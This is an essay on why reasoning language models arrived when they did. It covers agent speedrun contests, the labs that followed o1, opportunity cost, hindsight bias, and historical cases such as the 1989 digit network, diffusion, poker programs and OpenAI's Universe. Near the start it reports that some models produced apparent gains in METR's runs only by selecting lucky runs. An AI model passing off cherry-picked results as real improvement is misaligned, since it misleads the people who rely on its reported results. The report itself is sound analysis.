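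The models were also those of early 2025. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that a test run only once shows how the models of its time performed. The closest results from 2026 come from the same contest, but there the agents had to find their own improvements. In July, METR (2026) reported six long runs that started from a record set in March. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR measured the final code again, because the models had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement. The best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,000.

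AI systems have done better on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and mainly limits contestants to changing the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the parameters. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In its later *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company tested 18 models without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 without any description of the human solution, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

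The reasons for that difference bear on Greenblatt's view. According to Prime Intellect, almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but the weaker ones dropped a whole family of ideas after a single run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments from three random starting points and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Opus 5 set one of its records by going back to a setting it had already tried to tune. The ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect compared the models at an equal number of experiments.

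In this test, skill at running and interpreting experiments mattered more than having the idea. The ranking is rough, because results varied a lot between runs and the company continued only the most promising ones. The test also compared AI models, on a task where each experiment is short. Human teams may differ less from each other, although a team working on RL in 2022 waited longer for its results and had fewer chances to correct a wrong judgement.

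The speedrun's history is also evidence that people can get a great deal from published work. METR classified the speedrun's records up to March 2026 by where each idea came from. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted for 3.0, and their own inventions for only 1.6. The contestants could read each other's code, so this doesn't show that papers alone were enough.

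### How fast others followed o1

Other companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, even though OpenAI had kept the training recipe to itself and competitors couldn't learn it by visiting its offices or telephoning its engineers, as the laser builders had done. If unwritten knowledge had been the main obstacle, OpenAI should have kept its lead for a long time.

| Date | Company | Model |
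|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental release |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 |
| January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi 1.5 |

DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model about ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. Lambert lists 15 technical reports on reasoning models from January to mid-June 2025, by companies and research groups in several countries.

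Small reproductions came even faster. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the number game Countdown, in a project called TinyZero. The model learned to check its answers and search for better ones, and the team reported that the computing cost under $30. That figure excludes Alibaba's work on the base model, and skill at one number game is far from skill at competition mathematics. In March 2025, another group published Open-Reasoner-Zero, a fuller reproduction of RL from a base model, along with its data and the trained model.

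These followers had three advantages over the teams of 2022, and the dates help to separate their effects. One was a published recipe, which DeepSeek's R1 paper provided in January 2025. It explains much of the speed of TinyZero and later projects, but it came too late for the three models released in November and December 2024. It can't have helped Moonshot much with Kimi 1.5 either, since Lambert gives that model's report the same date as R1's. Several companies must therefore have worked out most of a recipe for themselves.

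They also had better base models than anyone had in 2022. This makes it hard to say how they would have done two years earlier, but it doesn't explain the rush in late 2024, because at least one suitable model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, was available before o1.

OpenAI's announcement in September 2024 showed everyone that the method worked. It also pointed competitors to RL on long chains of thought and included some examples of the model's reasoning. After that, a team whose run failed had good reason to blame its own work rather than the method, as MiniMax's engineers did. The note in *New Scientist* had given the British physicists similar confidence, but most of them still needed to go and see a laser. DeepSeek and Moonshot evidently didn't need an equivalent visit, perhaps because fewer details go unrecorded in software and a large laboratory can try many settings quickly.

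DeepSeek took longer to learn this than the ten weeks suggest, though. In February 2024 it had published the formula it later used for R1-Zero and trained a mathematics model with it, so its researchers had practical experience before o1 appeared. Other companies may have had unpublished projects. Fewer teams had also mastered the training than the number of reasoning models suggests, because a team could release a model made by distillation without knowing how to train one by RL. Taylor cited a result from Alibaba's Qwen team that RL took 17 times as much compute as distillation.

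So the followers' speed is good evidence against the strong version of this explanation, that only people with access to OpenAI's know-how could have succeeded. A weaker version could still be true, in which OpenAI spent a year or more finding out which details mattered, and others then found them faster because they knew there was something to find.

Experience with pretraining suggests that such knowledge later becomes easy to reuse. In OpenAI's 2025 video about GPT-4.5, a member of the team made an informed guess that five to ten people with the company's latest code and tools could now retrain GPT-4. Much of what the original team had to learn was by then part of the software, so a small group at OpenAI could use it without rediscovering it, but a small group elsewhere could not.

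### Talent, infrastructure and persistence

Taylor thinks people overrate individual talent. He told Interconnects that, in his experience, a lack of skill had never been the main obstacle to a language-model project. The leading laboratories all have very good people, he said, and the differences between their models come mostly from how well they get resources to those people. Machine learning is an experimental science, so progress depends on hard work, good infrastructure and compute. Even its more original advances, he said, come more from persistence than from inspiration.

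Taylor used o1 to illustrate which kind of talent matters. By 2022 many people could have said that models should think for longer, but he thinks o1 depended on people who ran experiment after experiment until a recipe worked.

Taylor's position is closer to Greenblatt's than it first appears. Taylor was arguing against the idea that a few brilliant individuals make the difference, but he accepts that some researchers are much more productive than others, and he names skills that matter, such as designing the smallest experiment that will answer a question. Both men think the details of training were harder than the idea. Greenblatt thinks getting those details right depends on good intuition, which is scarce, while Taylor expects that smart people with good infrastructure will eventually find what works.

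Prime Intellect's comparison supports Greenblatt's account more, because the models had similar hardware and ideas but used them very differently. The quick arrival of R1 and Kimi 1.5 fits Taylor's account better, since teams at separate companies found workable recipes once they were sure the approach was worth trying. Stories about exceptional researchers don't help settle the matter. According to an unconfirmed rumour, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind modern language models, found important bugs in Google's training code after he rejoined the company in 2024. Even if this were true, it wouldn't show whether he had rare intuition or was just the first person to look carefully.

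Taylor's account also leaves part of the delay unexplained. A team needs a reason to keep experimenting with a method that has brought only small gains, and in 2022 and 2023 its members usually had other work that looked more likely to succeed.

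## Why researchers left feasible ideas aside

In 2022, a laboratory could be fairly sure of getting a better model if it put its people and chips into a larger pretraining run or better pretraining text. Google, for example, had nearly quadrupled PaLM's score on the MATH benchmark by training it further on mathematical text. RL on chains of thought would have required some of the same people and chips, and its result was much less certain.

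The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the best thing its team could have done instead. Even a good, feasible idea can be a worse use of a laboratory's year than the next pretraining run.

### What a small trial is worth

Suppose a larger pretraining run has a 90% chance of adding 10 points to a model's test score, while RL has a 20% chance of adding 20 points and otherwise adds nothing. The expected gains are 9 points for pretraining and 4 for RL, so a laboratory should choose pretraining, even though RL could bring the larger improvement.

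It could also try RL on a small scale first. Say the trial uses 5% of the year's resources and so reduces whatever gain follows by 5%. If the trial succeeds, the laboratory puts everything else into RL, and if it fails, into pretraining. With a trial that always gives the right verdict, the expected gain is

$$0.95 \times (0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 9) \approx 10.6$$

Real trials are less reliable. In the earlier example, a good idea needed ten details to be right, and an attempt at it succeeded only 35% of the time.

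| Plan | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0 |
| RL only | 4.0 |
| Trial first, always right | 10.6 |
| Trial first, recognises a working idea 35% of the time | 9.3 |
| The same trial, if RL has only a 10% chance of working | 8.9 |

These numbers are invented, but in every row the laboratory is right to put off a large RL run until it has better evidence. Skipping the small trial makes sense only in the last row, where the laboratory doubts both the idea and the trial. Opportunity cost therefore explains the missing trials only if researchers were also pessimistic about RL.

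Greenblatt's remark about low-hanging fruit gives another reason to wait. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, he adds that improvements in machine learning usually stack with little interference. If so, a laboratory can take the easy gains first and still add the hard one later, and RL will probably work better on the stronger base model. By waiting, though, the laboratory risks a competitor achieving the hard gain first.

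Opportunity costs can also change suddenly. In 2022 DeepMind had a model called Gato that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, and many people expected a larger version. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, ChatGPT's success ended that research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the company's two AI laboratories and set DeepMind to work on a rival language model. On Gwern's account, Gato's prospects were no worse than before, but work on language models had become more valuable. He was watching from outside, so he may be missing other reasons.

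### How OpenAI's reasoning group grew

The group behind o1 grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, a podcast interview with Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and its successor o3 before he left for the coding company Cursor. Much of the growth came once o1 was becoming a product and needed people for safety, tools and deployment, so the larger number is a poor measure of how much research the idea required.

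Any large laboratory could have spared a dozen people, so a shortage of staff can't explain why others didn't make the same bet. A shortage of chips can't be ruled out, because OpenAI hasn't published how many the group had or which projects lost chips to it.

Latent Space gives two reasons why the group kept going. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him, were convinced that RL would work. Small prototypes had also reasoned with surprising accuracy about mathematics problems. In terms of the example above, the company's leaders already thought the idea was likely to work, and then got a good result from a small trial.

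Three members of the team gave a similar account soon after o1's release, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that much of the years of research behind o1 hadn't worked out, but that the leadership kept investing "despite the initial setbacks". Lightman had been less sure. He had worked mostly on mathematics during his two and a half years at the company, and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for it. He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", beat all of those systems and began to go back and correct its own mistakes.

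Even inside this group, people sometimes overlooked the simplest option. The researchers had long discussed how to make a model notice its errors. Brown said they eventually decided to let it think for longer, at least as a baseline for judging cleverer methods, and the behaviour appeared almost by itself. Lightman recalled that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it improved each time they did.

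This story is lighthearted and comes from the people whose project succeeded, but it suggests that OpenAI's leaders supported the project for longer than its early results alone would have justified. Leaders with no particular confidence in RL would probably have moved those dozen people to something else.

### How researchers lost faith in RL

Such faith was unusual by then. Brown told Sequoia Capital that when he was a doctoral student, from about 2015 to 2019, deep RL (RL with large neural networks) was the most fashionable subject in AI. Its greatest success was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. GPT-3 then achieved a great deal without deep RL, and many researchers stopped believing in it or switched to other work.

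The fashion also led researchers to concentrate on learning from scratch, which took them away from the approach used in o1. AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games and only then improved by RL. Brown said many in the field regarded the human data as an impurity, and the next version, AlphaZero, used none and played better. A reasoning model such as o1 instead starts from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

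Brown thinks people underrated AlphaGo's hint that thinking time was valuable. AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds on each move, and it was noticeably weaker than the top human players if it had to play instantly. But it used that time for a kind of search that suits Go and doesn't carry over to a game like poker, let alone to ordinary language, so it didn't show how a language model could use thinking time.

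The pessimism had good grounds. According to Latent Space, Nair says that most RL research from 2017 to 2022 achieved little because researchers tuned their methods too closely to particular benchmarks, the methods had too many hidden settings, and the field rewarded complicated ideas over simple ones that would work elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues had already found the problem of hidden settings in PPO in 2020.

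Still, the evidence came from programs that start with no knowledge and learn to run or play games. A language model that already solves a third of the problems is a different starting point, and few people had experience using RL on such a model. The leading laboratories hadn't abandoned RL either. OpenAI was using it to train models on human ratings. Its researchers may have had to overcome a low opinion of RL, but they had the skills and software to test it.

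### Doubts about scaling

Pessimism about language models came earlier and may have held back the base models themselves. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Within six months the paper had won a prize, people had spent months marvelling at the model's writing, and researchers were claiming they had expected it all along.

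Two years after the paper, Gwern still considered scaling a minority view. He said that most deep-learning researchers had no interest in it, and that many were openly hostile and dismissed larger models as mere engineering. He may have exaggerated the number of critics, because he had argued for scaling since 2020 and was writing against them. He also listed DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook among the organisations already training very large models. The scepticism he described was probably stronger in universities than in the few companies that could have trained a reasoning model.

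DeepMind's slowness to build a large language model is harder to attribute to hostility. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former employee, assumes that the laboratory had the ability and the resources, and attributes the delay to how DeepMind chose its projects. Go and protein folding were problems that a team could demonstrably solve. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew beforehand how much training it would need to become impressive. It was also unclear whether such a project would lead to a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, and reviewers at machine-learning conferences often rejected engineering work for its lack of novelty. OpenAI was less concerned with academic prestige. It also had something to prove, and in 2019 many people saw it as a company without a clear focus.

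The essay's first point doesn't apply to reasoning. Mathematics offered the kind of target DeepMind liked, a score on difficult problems with known answers, and the laboratory tested rewards on GSM8K in 2022. The essay's point about novelty applies better. After STaR was published, reviewers would have found little new in a larger run of roughly the same method, however much it improved the model. Researchers at a laboratory that rewarded original papers therefore had little reason to spend a year on it.

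### The price of long answers

A company that serves millions of people also has to consider the cost and speed of each answer. On the competition problems mentioned earlier, R1's answers were about twelve times as long as GPT-4o's, so at the same price per token they would cost about twelve times as much. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-4o's answer would take 14 seconds and R1's nearly three minutes.

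In 2023, when companies were competing to release chatbots to the public, few product managers would have asked for long answers. Some researchers also preferred short answers, including Nye and colleagues in their 2021 proposal.

The Chinese company Moonshot focused on long inputs. Its first model, released in October 2023, accepted 200,000 characters of text. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, Yang says that "lossless long context is everything". He thought that the main value of AI products would be in personal interaction, and that a model should adapt to its users by keeping their whole history in its input, without further training.

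Long inputs are much easier to serve than long outputs, because a model can read a document's tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. A company could therefore let users submit very long documents at a tolerable price while very long answers were still expensive. Yang's reasons concern personalisation, so they show that Moonshot had another priority, but not that it had considered and rejected long chains of thought. This priority didn't delay the company for long and may have helped it, since Moonshot later made long context a central part of the RL that produced Kimi 1.5.

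Serving cost explains a late product better than it explains a late discovery. A laboratory could have trained a slow, expensive model for its own use to learn whether the method worked, and university researchers had no customers to serve. Long answers were still expensive in September 2024, but OpenAI released o1 anyway because it knew by then how the extra tokens would improve the answers.

### What hindsight does to the question

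Knowing that the method worked makes all of these reasons look weaker than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had people read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judge how likely each of several outcomes had been. He first told some of them how the event had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. People rated the outcome they had heard as more likely, and the facts that pointed to it as more relevant, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

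The STaR paper is also easy to misread in hindsight. A reader who knows about o1 notices the passage connecting the method to RL and overlooks the 10.7% score on GSM8K. Researchers in 2022 could see both, and the obvious response was to act on the low score.

Hindsight also removes the competition. Imagine that a laboratory in 2022 has twenty equally promising directions, that exactly one will pay off, and that it can test four a year, one after another. The successful direction is equally likely to be in any place in the queue, so on average it is the 10.5th. The expected wait is

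$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1+2+\dots+20}{20} = \frac{10.5}{4} \approx 2.6\ \text{years}$$

Each test in this laboratory takes three months, and there is a 60% chance that the wait for the right idea will be longer than two years, even though nobody there is slow or foolish. Someone looking back will ask why the laboratory ignored such an obvious idea.

The wait is much longer if a good idea can fail its test. Suppose again that an attempt at a good idea succeeds only 35% of the time, and that the laboratory restarts its list whenever it reaches the end without a success. The average wait is then about twelve years. A sensible laboratory would instead repeat its most promising failures, but it would have to guess which ones those were.

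Real lists of directions from the time were about this long. In 2022 Gwern set out what he expected from the next two years, including progress in video, music, robots, tables of data, brain recordings and models that keep learning after release. He also suggested, in two or three sentences, that GPT-3 might write its own hard questions, answer each one many times, and train on the most common answers. This was close to what later worked, except that o1's successors used a known answer instead of a majority vote. Some of his other directions also succeeded, and he notes that researchers later abandoned at least one, the question of whether larger models would be harder to fool.

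The recollections of OpenAI's staff need the same caution. Brown and Nair both describe early conviction among the company's leaders, but journalists interview the people whose convictions turned out to be right. If robots had succeeded first, journalists would now be interviewing people about their early conviction in robotics. Akkaya joined OpenAI to work on robotics because she thought it was the way to human-level AI, but the work ran into obstacles. She told Sequoia Capital that she had been wrong several times about how to get there.

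### Whether every laboratory could have held back

OpenAI's other priorities don't explain why no other laboratory or start-up got there first. The twenty-direction example makes this objection more precise. If $m$ laboratories each work through the list in their own random order, the expected wait until the first success is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left(\frac{j}{20}\right)^{m}\ \text{years}$$

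If they all follow the same order, extra laboratories make no difference.

| Laboratories | Wait if each chooses its own order | Wait if all use the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 | 1.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 0.6 years | 2.6 years |

Ten independent laboratories would have needed about seven months. Rival priorities can therefore explain a delay of more than two years only if very few laboratories were actually competing or most of them ranked their options similarly. If every laboratory had placed RL among the last five of the twenty options, the wait would have been four to five years, regardless of the number of laboratories.

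Fewer groups were competing than the number of companies suggests. A start-up that paid to use GPT-4 couldn't run its own RL on it, because OpenAI kept the parameters private. Before Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, hardly anyone outside the largest laboratories had a base model worth training with RL, and Havrilla and colleagues found that even Llama 2 was a poor starting point. That leaves perhaps three to five serious candidates in 2022, and for that many the wait in the table is still only 1.0 to 1.4 years.

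Shared beliefs could account for the rest. Researchers at these laboratories read the same papers, attended the same conferences and often changed employers, and they had all seen disappointing results from deep RL. But their beliefs were not identical. DeepMind had built its reputation on RL and had more reason than anyone to trust it. It ran the most careful trial of 2022 and got a clear improvement.

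That trial also undermines the premise that nobody tried the method. Several teams did before o1, mostly with modest gains, but none publicly took it much further. A shared belief that RL adds only a little to a good model would explain this well, and the teams' own results supported that belief.

The best public evidence that beliefs mattered is the rush of reasoning models from other companies in the three months after o1. Those companies' expectations changed in that time, while their chips and base models can't have changed much. DeepSeek already had experience with the method, so the announcement may have done more to speed up its work than to start it.

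The laboratories' internal records from 2022 and 2023 could settle much of this. If shared pessimism was the main cause, the records should contain proposals for RL on reasoning that managers at several companies rejected without a trial, for similar reasons. If the main cause was opportunity cost, they should show that managers approved such proposals but then gave the chips to pretraining or to a product. Logs full of failed runs would be evidence of bugs and weak base models. Forecasts made before o1's release in September 2024 would also help, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit o1. For now, the evidence is mainly the recollections of people at OpenAI, who describe both early failures and leaders who kept funding the work.

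## Other AI ideas that came later than they could have

Base models, chips, know-how and beliefs all changed together between 2022 and 2024, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to the delay before reasoning models. It is easier to separate the causes of delay for other late ideas, because in some cases fewer things changed, and in one case a researcher repeated the old work with new methods.

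### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs published *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, an early practical use of neural networks. Their network had fewer than 10,000 parameters. They trained it for three days on a workstation, using 7,291 images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 5.0% of 2,007 separate test images.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the network in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He didn't have the original images, so he shrank some from a later collection. After 90 seconds of training on a laptop, his copy misclassified 4.1% of the test digits. He then kept the network the same size and added newer methods, including a different measure of error, a better optimiser, small random shifts of the training images, and dropout, which switches off random parts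 of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. Finally, he trained both versions on about seven times as many images.

| Test error | 7,291 training images | About 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.1% | about 2.7% |
| Modern methods | 1.6% | about 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. The improved training took several times as long but would still have finished in less than two weeks on the 1989 workstation. Few claims of earlier feasibility have such direct support, because someone trained the better model at the old size.

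The rerun doesn't show that LeCun's team could have found these methods in 1989. Each run took three days, so one workstation could do about 120 in a year. Karpathy's laptop could do that many in three hours. Some of the additions are simple to describe, but a researcher has to try many simple ideas to learn which ones help.

### Making pictures by removing noise

Many of today's image generators use diffusion, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They added noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise was left, and trained a neural network to undo each step. The network could then start from pure noise and work backwards to a new picture. The results were rough, and most researchers were more interested in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 method that produced a picture in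 one pass.

Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made diffusion work well five years later, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Let $x_0$ be a picture and $\epsilon$ random noise. The noisy picture at step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. Ho and colleagues gave the network $x_t$ and had it guess the noise. They trained it to minimise the squared error of the guess:

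$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Under the theory behind the method, this error should be multiplied by a weight that differs from step to step and is largest when the picture has hardly any noise. Ho and colleagues left the weight out, which lowered the usual measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 13.51 to 3.17 on a standard set of small pictures. Most GANs scored worse. A team that trained the same network with the theoretically correct weights would have had a mediocre image generator and no obvious sign of a mistake.

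Other things had changed since 2015. Ho and colleagues used a better network design, parts of which date from 2015 to 2018, and drew on a closely related method that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had reached by another route in 2019. But compute was probably not the obstacle for small pictures. Ho and colleagues trained their model in under 11 hours on eight processor cores designed for neural networks. The graphics cards of 2015 were several times slower, so a similar run would have taken days.

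The case that diffusion could have come earlier, perhaps in 2016 or 2017, is therefore fairly strong, though it rests on estimates rather than a rerun on old hardware. The causes of the delay are familiar from reasoning models. A poorly chosen detail made the method look weak, and researchers had little reason to look for that detail because a rival method produced better pictures. Diffusion also needed up to a thousand passes through the network for each picture, which must have looked like a serious disadvantage before anyone knew how good the pictures would be.

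### Letting a poker program think

In March 2025 Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, said that certain reasoning systems could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach and algorithms. He was talking about his earlier work on programs that play games, especially poker. TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI 'reasoning' models could've arrived decades ago* (2025) first implied that he meant models like o1, but was later corrected.

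For years, research groups entered their poker programs in an annual competition. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, recalls that it "turned into a competition of scaling models". Each group calculated as large and detailed a strategy as it could beforehand, and the program then played from it almost at once. In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands with a program of this kind, Claudico. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 7,300 in total. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game.)

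A person facing a difficult decision would have stopped to think. Chess programs had done the equivalent for decades by searching through possible moves, but the same kind of search fails in poker. In chess, the best move depends only on the current position, while in poker it also depends on what the opponent believes about the hidden cards. If a program bluffs with every weak hand in some situation, a good opponent will learn to call, and the bluffs will lose money. The program therefore has to plan for every hand it could hold from the opponent's point of view, not just the one it has. Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, did this roughly as follows.

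1. Before the match, the program calculates a coarse strategy for the whole game, treating similar hands as identical.
2. During a hand, it works out how likely each player is to hold each combination of cards, given the betting so far.
3. It recalculates the rest of the hand in finer detail, for all those combinations together. It accepts a new strategy only if the opponent can't exploit it more than the old one.
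4. It acts, and recalculates again if the opponent makes a bet that the plan didn't include.

In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's new poker program, Libratus, beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown later said in a TED talk that letting a program think for 20 seconds in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times as long.

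Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker after about 12,400 core-hours of training, where a core-hour is one hour of work by one processor core. If a core in 1999 was fifty times slower, the training would have taken 620,000 core-hours, or 26 days on a thousand processors. A government laboratory could have managed that, but a university group probably couldn't. The algorithm didn't exist yet either. Pluribus used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and shifts towards the choices it regrets not having made, and researchers at the University of Alberta only published that method in 2007. Brown's claim is therefore plausible for about 2010, but for 20 years before Pluribus it is true only of someone who already had the algorithm.

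Brown doesn't extend the claim to language models. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says reasoning models could have come somewhat sooner, but thinks the method would have added almost nothing to GPT-2. A poker program can use extra time well because the rules specify exactly what could happen next, whereas a language model has to write its own next steps, which are bad if the model is weak.

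### GPT-2 in 2005, and GPT-3.5 in 2018

GPT-2 was the first of OpenAI's language models to impress a wide public, in 2019. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimates that its training took about 10²¹ FLOP and asks why nobody did it in 2005. The most powerful computer of that year was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. By November 2005 it could do $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations a second, so the training would have taken

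$$\frac{10^{21}}{2.8\times10^{14}} \approx 3.6\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 41 days. That assumes the machine ran at full speed. Large training runs often use only about a third of a machine's peak, which would make it four months.

In 2005, a search company could probably have supplied as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which was 40 gigabytes from over 8 million web documents, though one of the blog's readers doubted that there was enough. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007) describes simpler language models, based on counts of short word sequences, that Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built from up to two trillion words and punctuation marks, many times the amount of text used for GPT-2.

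The know-how is a bigger problem. Dynomight lists the inventions that nobody had in 2005, including the transformer and the optimiser that laboratories use to train language models. But the list doesn't explain why nobody had invented them, or why nobody built giant computers for language.

In the essay, dynomight explains the delay by comparing language models with the moon landing. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, it knew the physics and was sure that success would be worth a great deal. Someone planning a language model in 2000 didn't know how to improve it, what it would cost, how long it would take or whether it would work well. So researchers moved in small steps. Cheaper compute let them try models that needed more of it, promising results attracted more people and money, and those produced more ideas. dynomight then imagines that civilisation collapses and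 its descendants get back to the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10²¹ FLOP of training on text produces something useful. He calls the outcome debatable but guesses that they would build the model sooner than we did.

This is a weak argument that the idea was feasible in 2005, because it requires so many inventions, but it explains well why nobody tried. It also fits how quickly other companies followed o1.

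John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and invented PPO, made a less extreme claim in a December 2025 interview with Cursor (2025). According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he thought that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. OpenAI reached it in 2022. As evidence that this doesn't take a large team, he mentioned nanoGPT, a small program, written by one person, that trains GPT-2-sized models on a single machine.

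We can roughly estimate how much hardware those few people would have needed by using GPT-3's training compute, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in place of GPT-3.5's, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Nvidia's V100, the best widely available chip of 2018, could do about $4\times10^{13}$ operations a second in practice, assuming it ran at a third of its peak.

Training would have cost less with methods that were discovered later. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. The 2026 run used eight chips for about three hours, or at most 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If dynomight's estimate of the computation used for the original is right, better methods reduced the computation at least elevenfold, and cheaper, faster hardware accounts for the rest of the fall in cost. The table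 applies a tenfold saving to GPT-3.

| V100 chips | GPT-3's compute | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one machine) | 30 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 2.4 years | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 3 months | 9 days |

So a few people could have done it, but they would have needed about a hundred chips, which several companies had at the time. Schulman's claim holds up well on hardware. It explains less about the delay, because with full hindsight the team would also have known how large to make the model and that the work would be worth the money.

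Even a team that knew the direction would have needed time for engineering. Brown told Sequoia Capital that once GPT-2 and GPT-3 were out, it was fairly clear that more data and more chips would make such models much better, but that getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 still took years. He expected the same of o1's successors.

### OpenAI's Universe, a project that started too early

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs for training AI agents. An agent took the screen's pixels as input and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped to train one agent on many of these programs so that it would learn to use new ones quickly.

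Universe didn't work. Schulman told Cursor that the system was unwieldy and the models didn't generalise from one task to another, though he still thinks the idea was right and perhaps a decade early. The system was unwieldy partly because its programs ran in real time over a remote connection, so agents gathered experience slowly. Most research on games used simulators that run far faster than real life.

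Its agents also learned from scratch, with no knowledge of the world, so they couldn't read the labels on a web form and didn't know what a form was for. Suppose a form takes ten correct actions in a row, and an agent acting at random has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It would complete the form with probability $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$, so it would effectively never earn a reward to learn from. A model that can read might get each action right 80% of the time and complete the form in about 11% of attempts, which is often enough for RL to work.

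Agents that use a computer through its screen became products only once they could start from a large pretrained model. Anthropic released one in October 2024 and OpenAI in January 2025, about eight years after Universe. No choice of settings could have supplied such a model in 2016, so the claim that Universe could have succeeded then is very weak.

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in 2023 with plugins, which connected ChatGPT to web search and other companies' apps. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said plugins failed because the models weren't ready (The Decoder, *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*).

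In 2017 a sensible observer could hardly have told Universe from diffusion, because both were attractive ideas with disappointing results. Diffusion only needed better details, but Universe could not work well until a different technology arrived. Someone deciding whether to continue a project would have had to guess which of these it needed, and researchers who had been through a few projects like Universe had reason to suspect that better details would not be enough.

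### Would somebody else have done it?

Researchers have argued about the timing of RL from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 in 2019 and to ChatGPT in 2022. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, believes others would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially. John Schulman's group, which built ChatGPT, specialised in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thinks it would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. He thinks laboratories would have gone without RLHF only if a cruder method had worked just as well.

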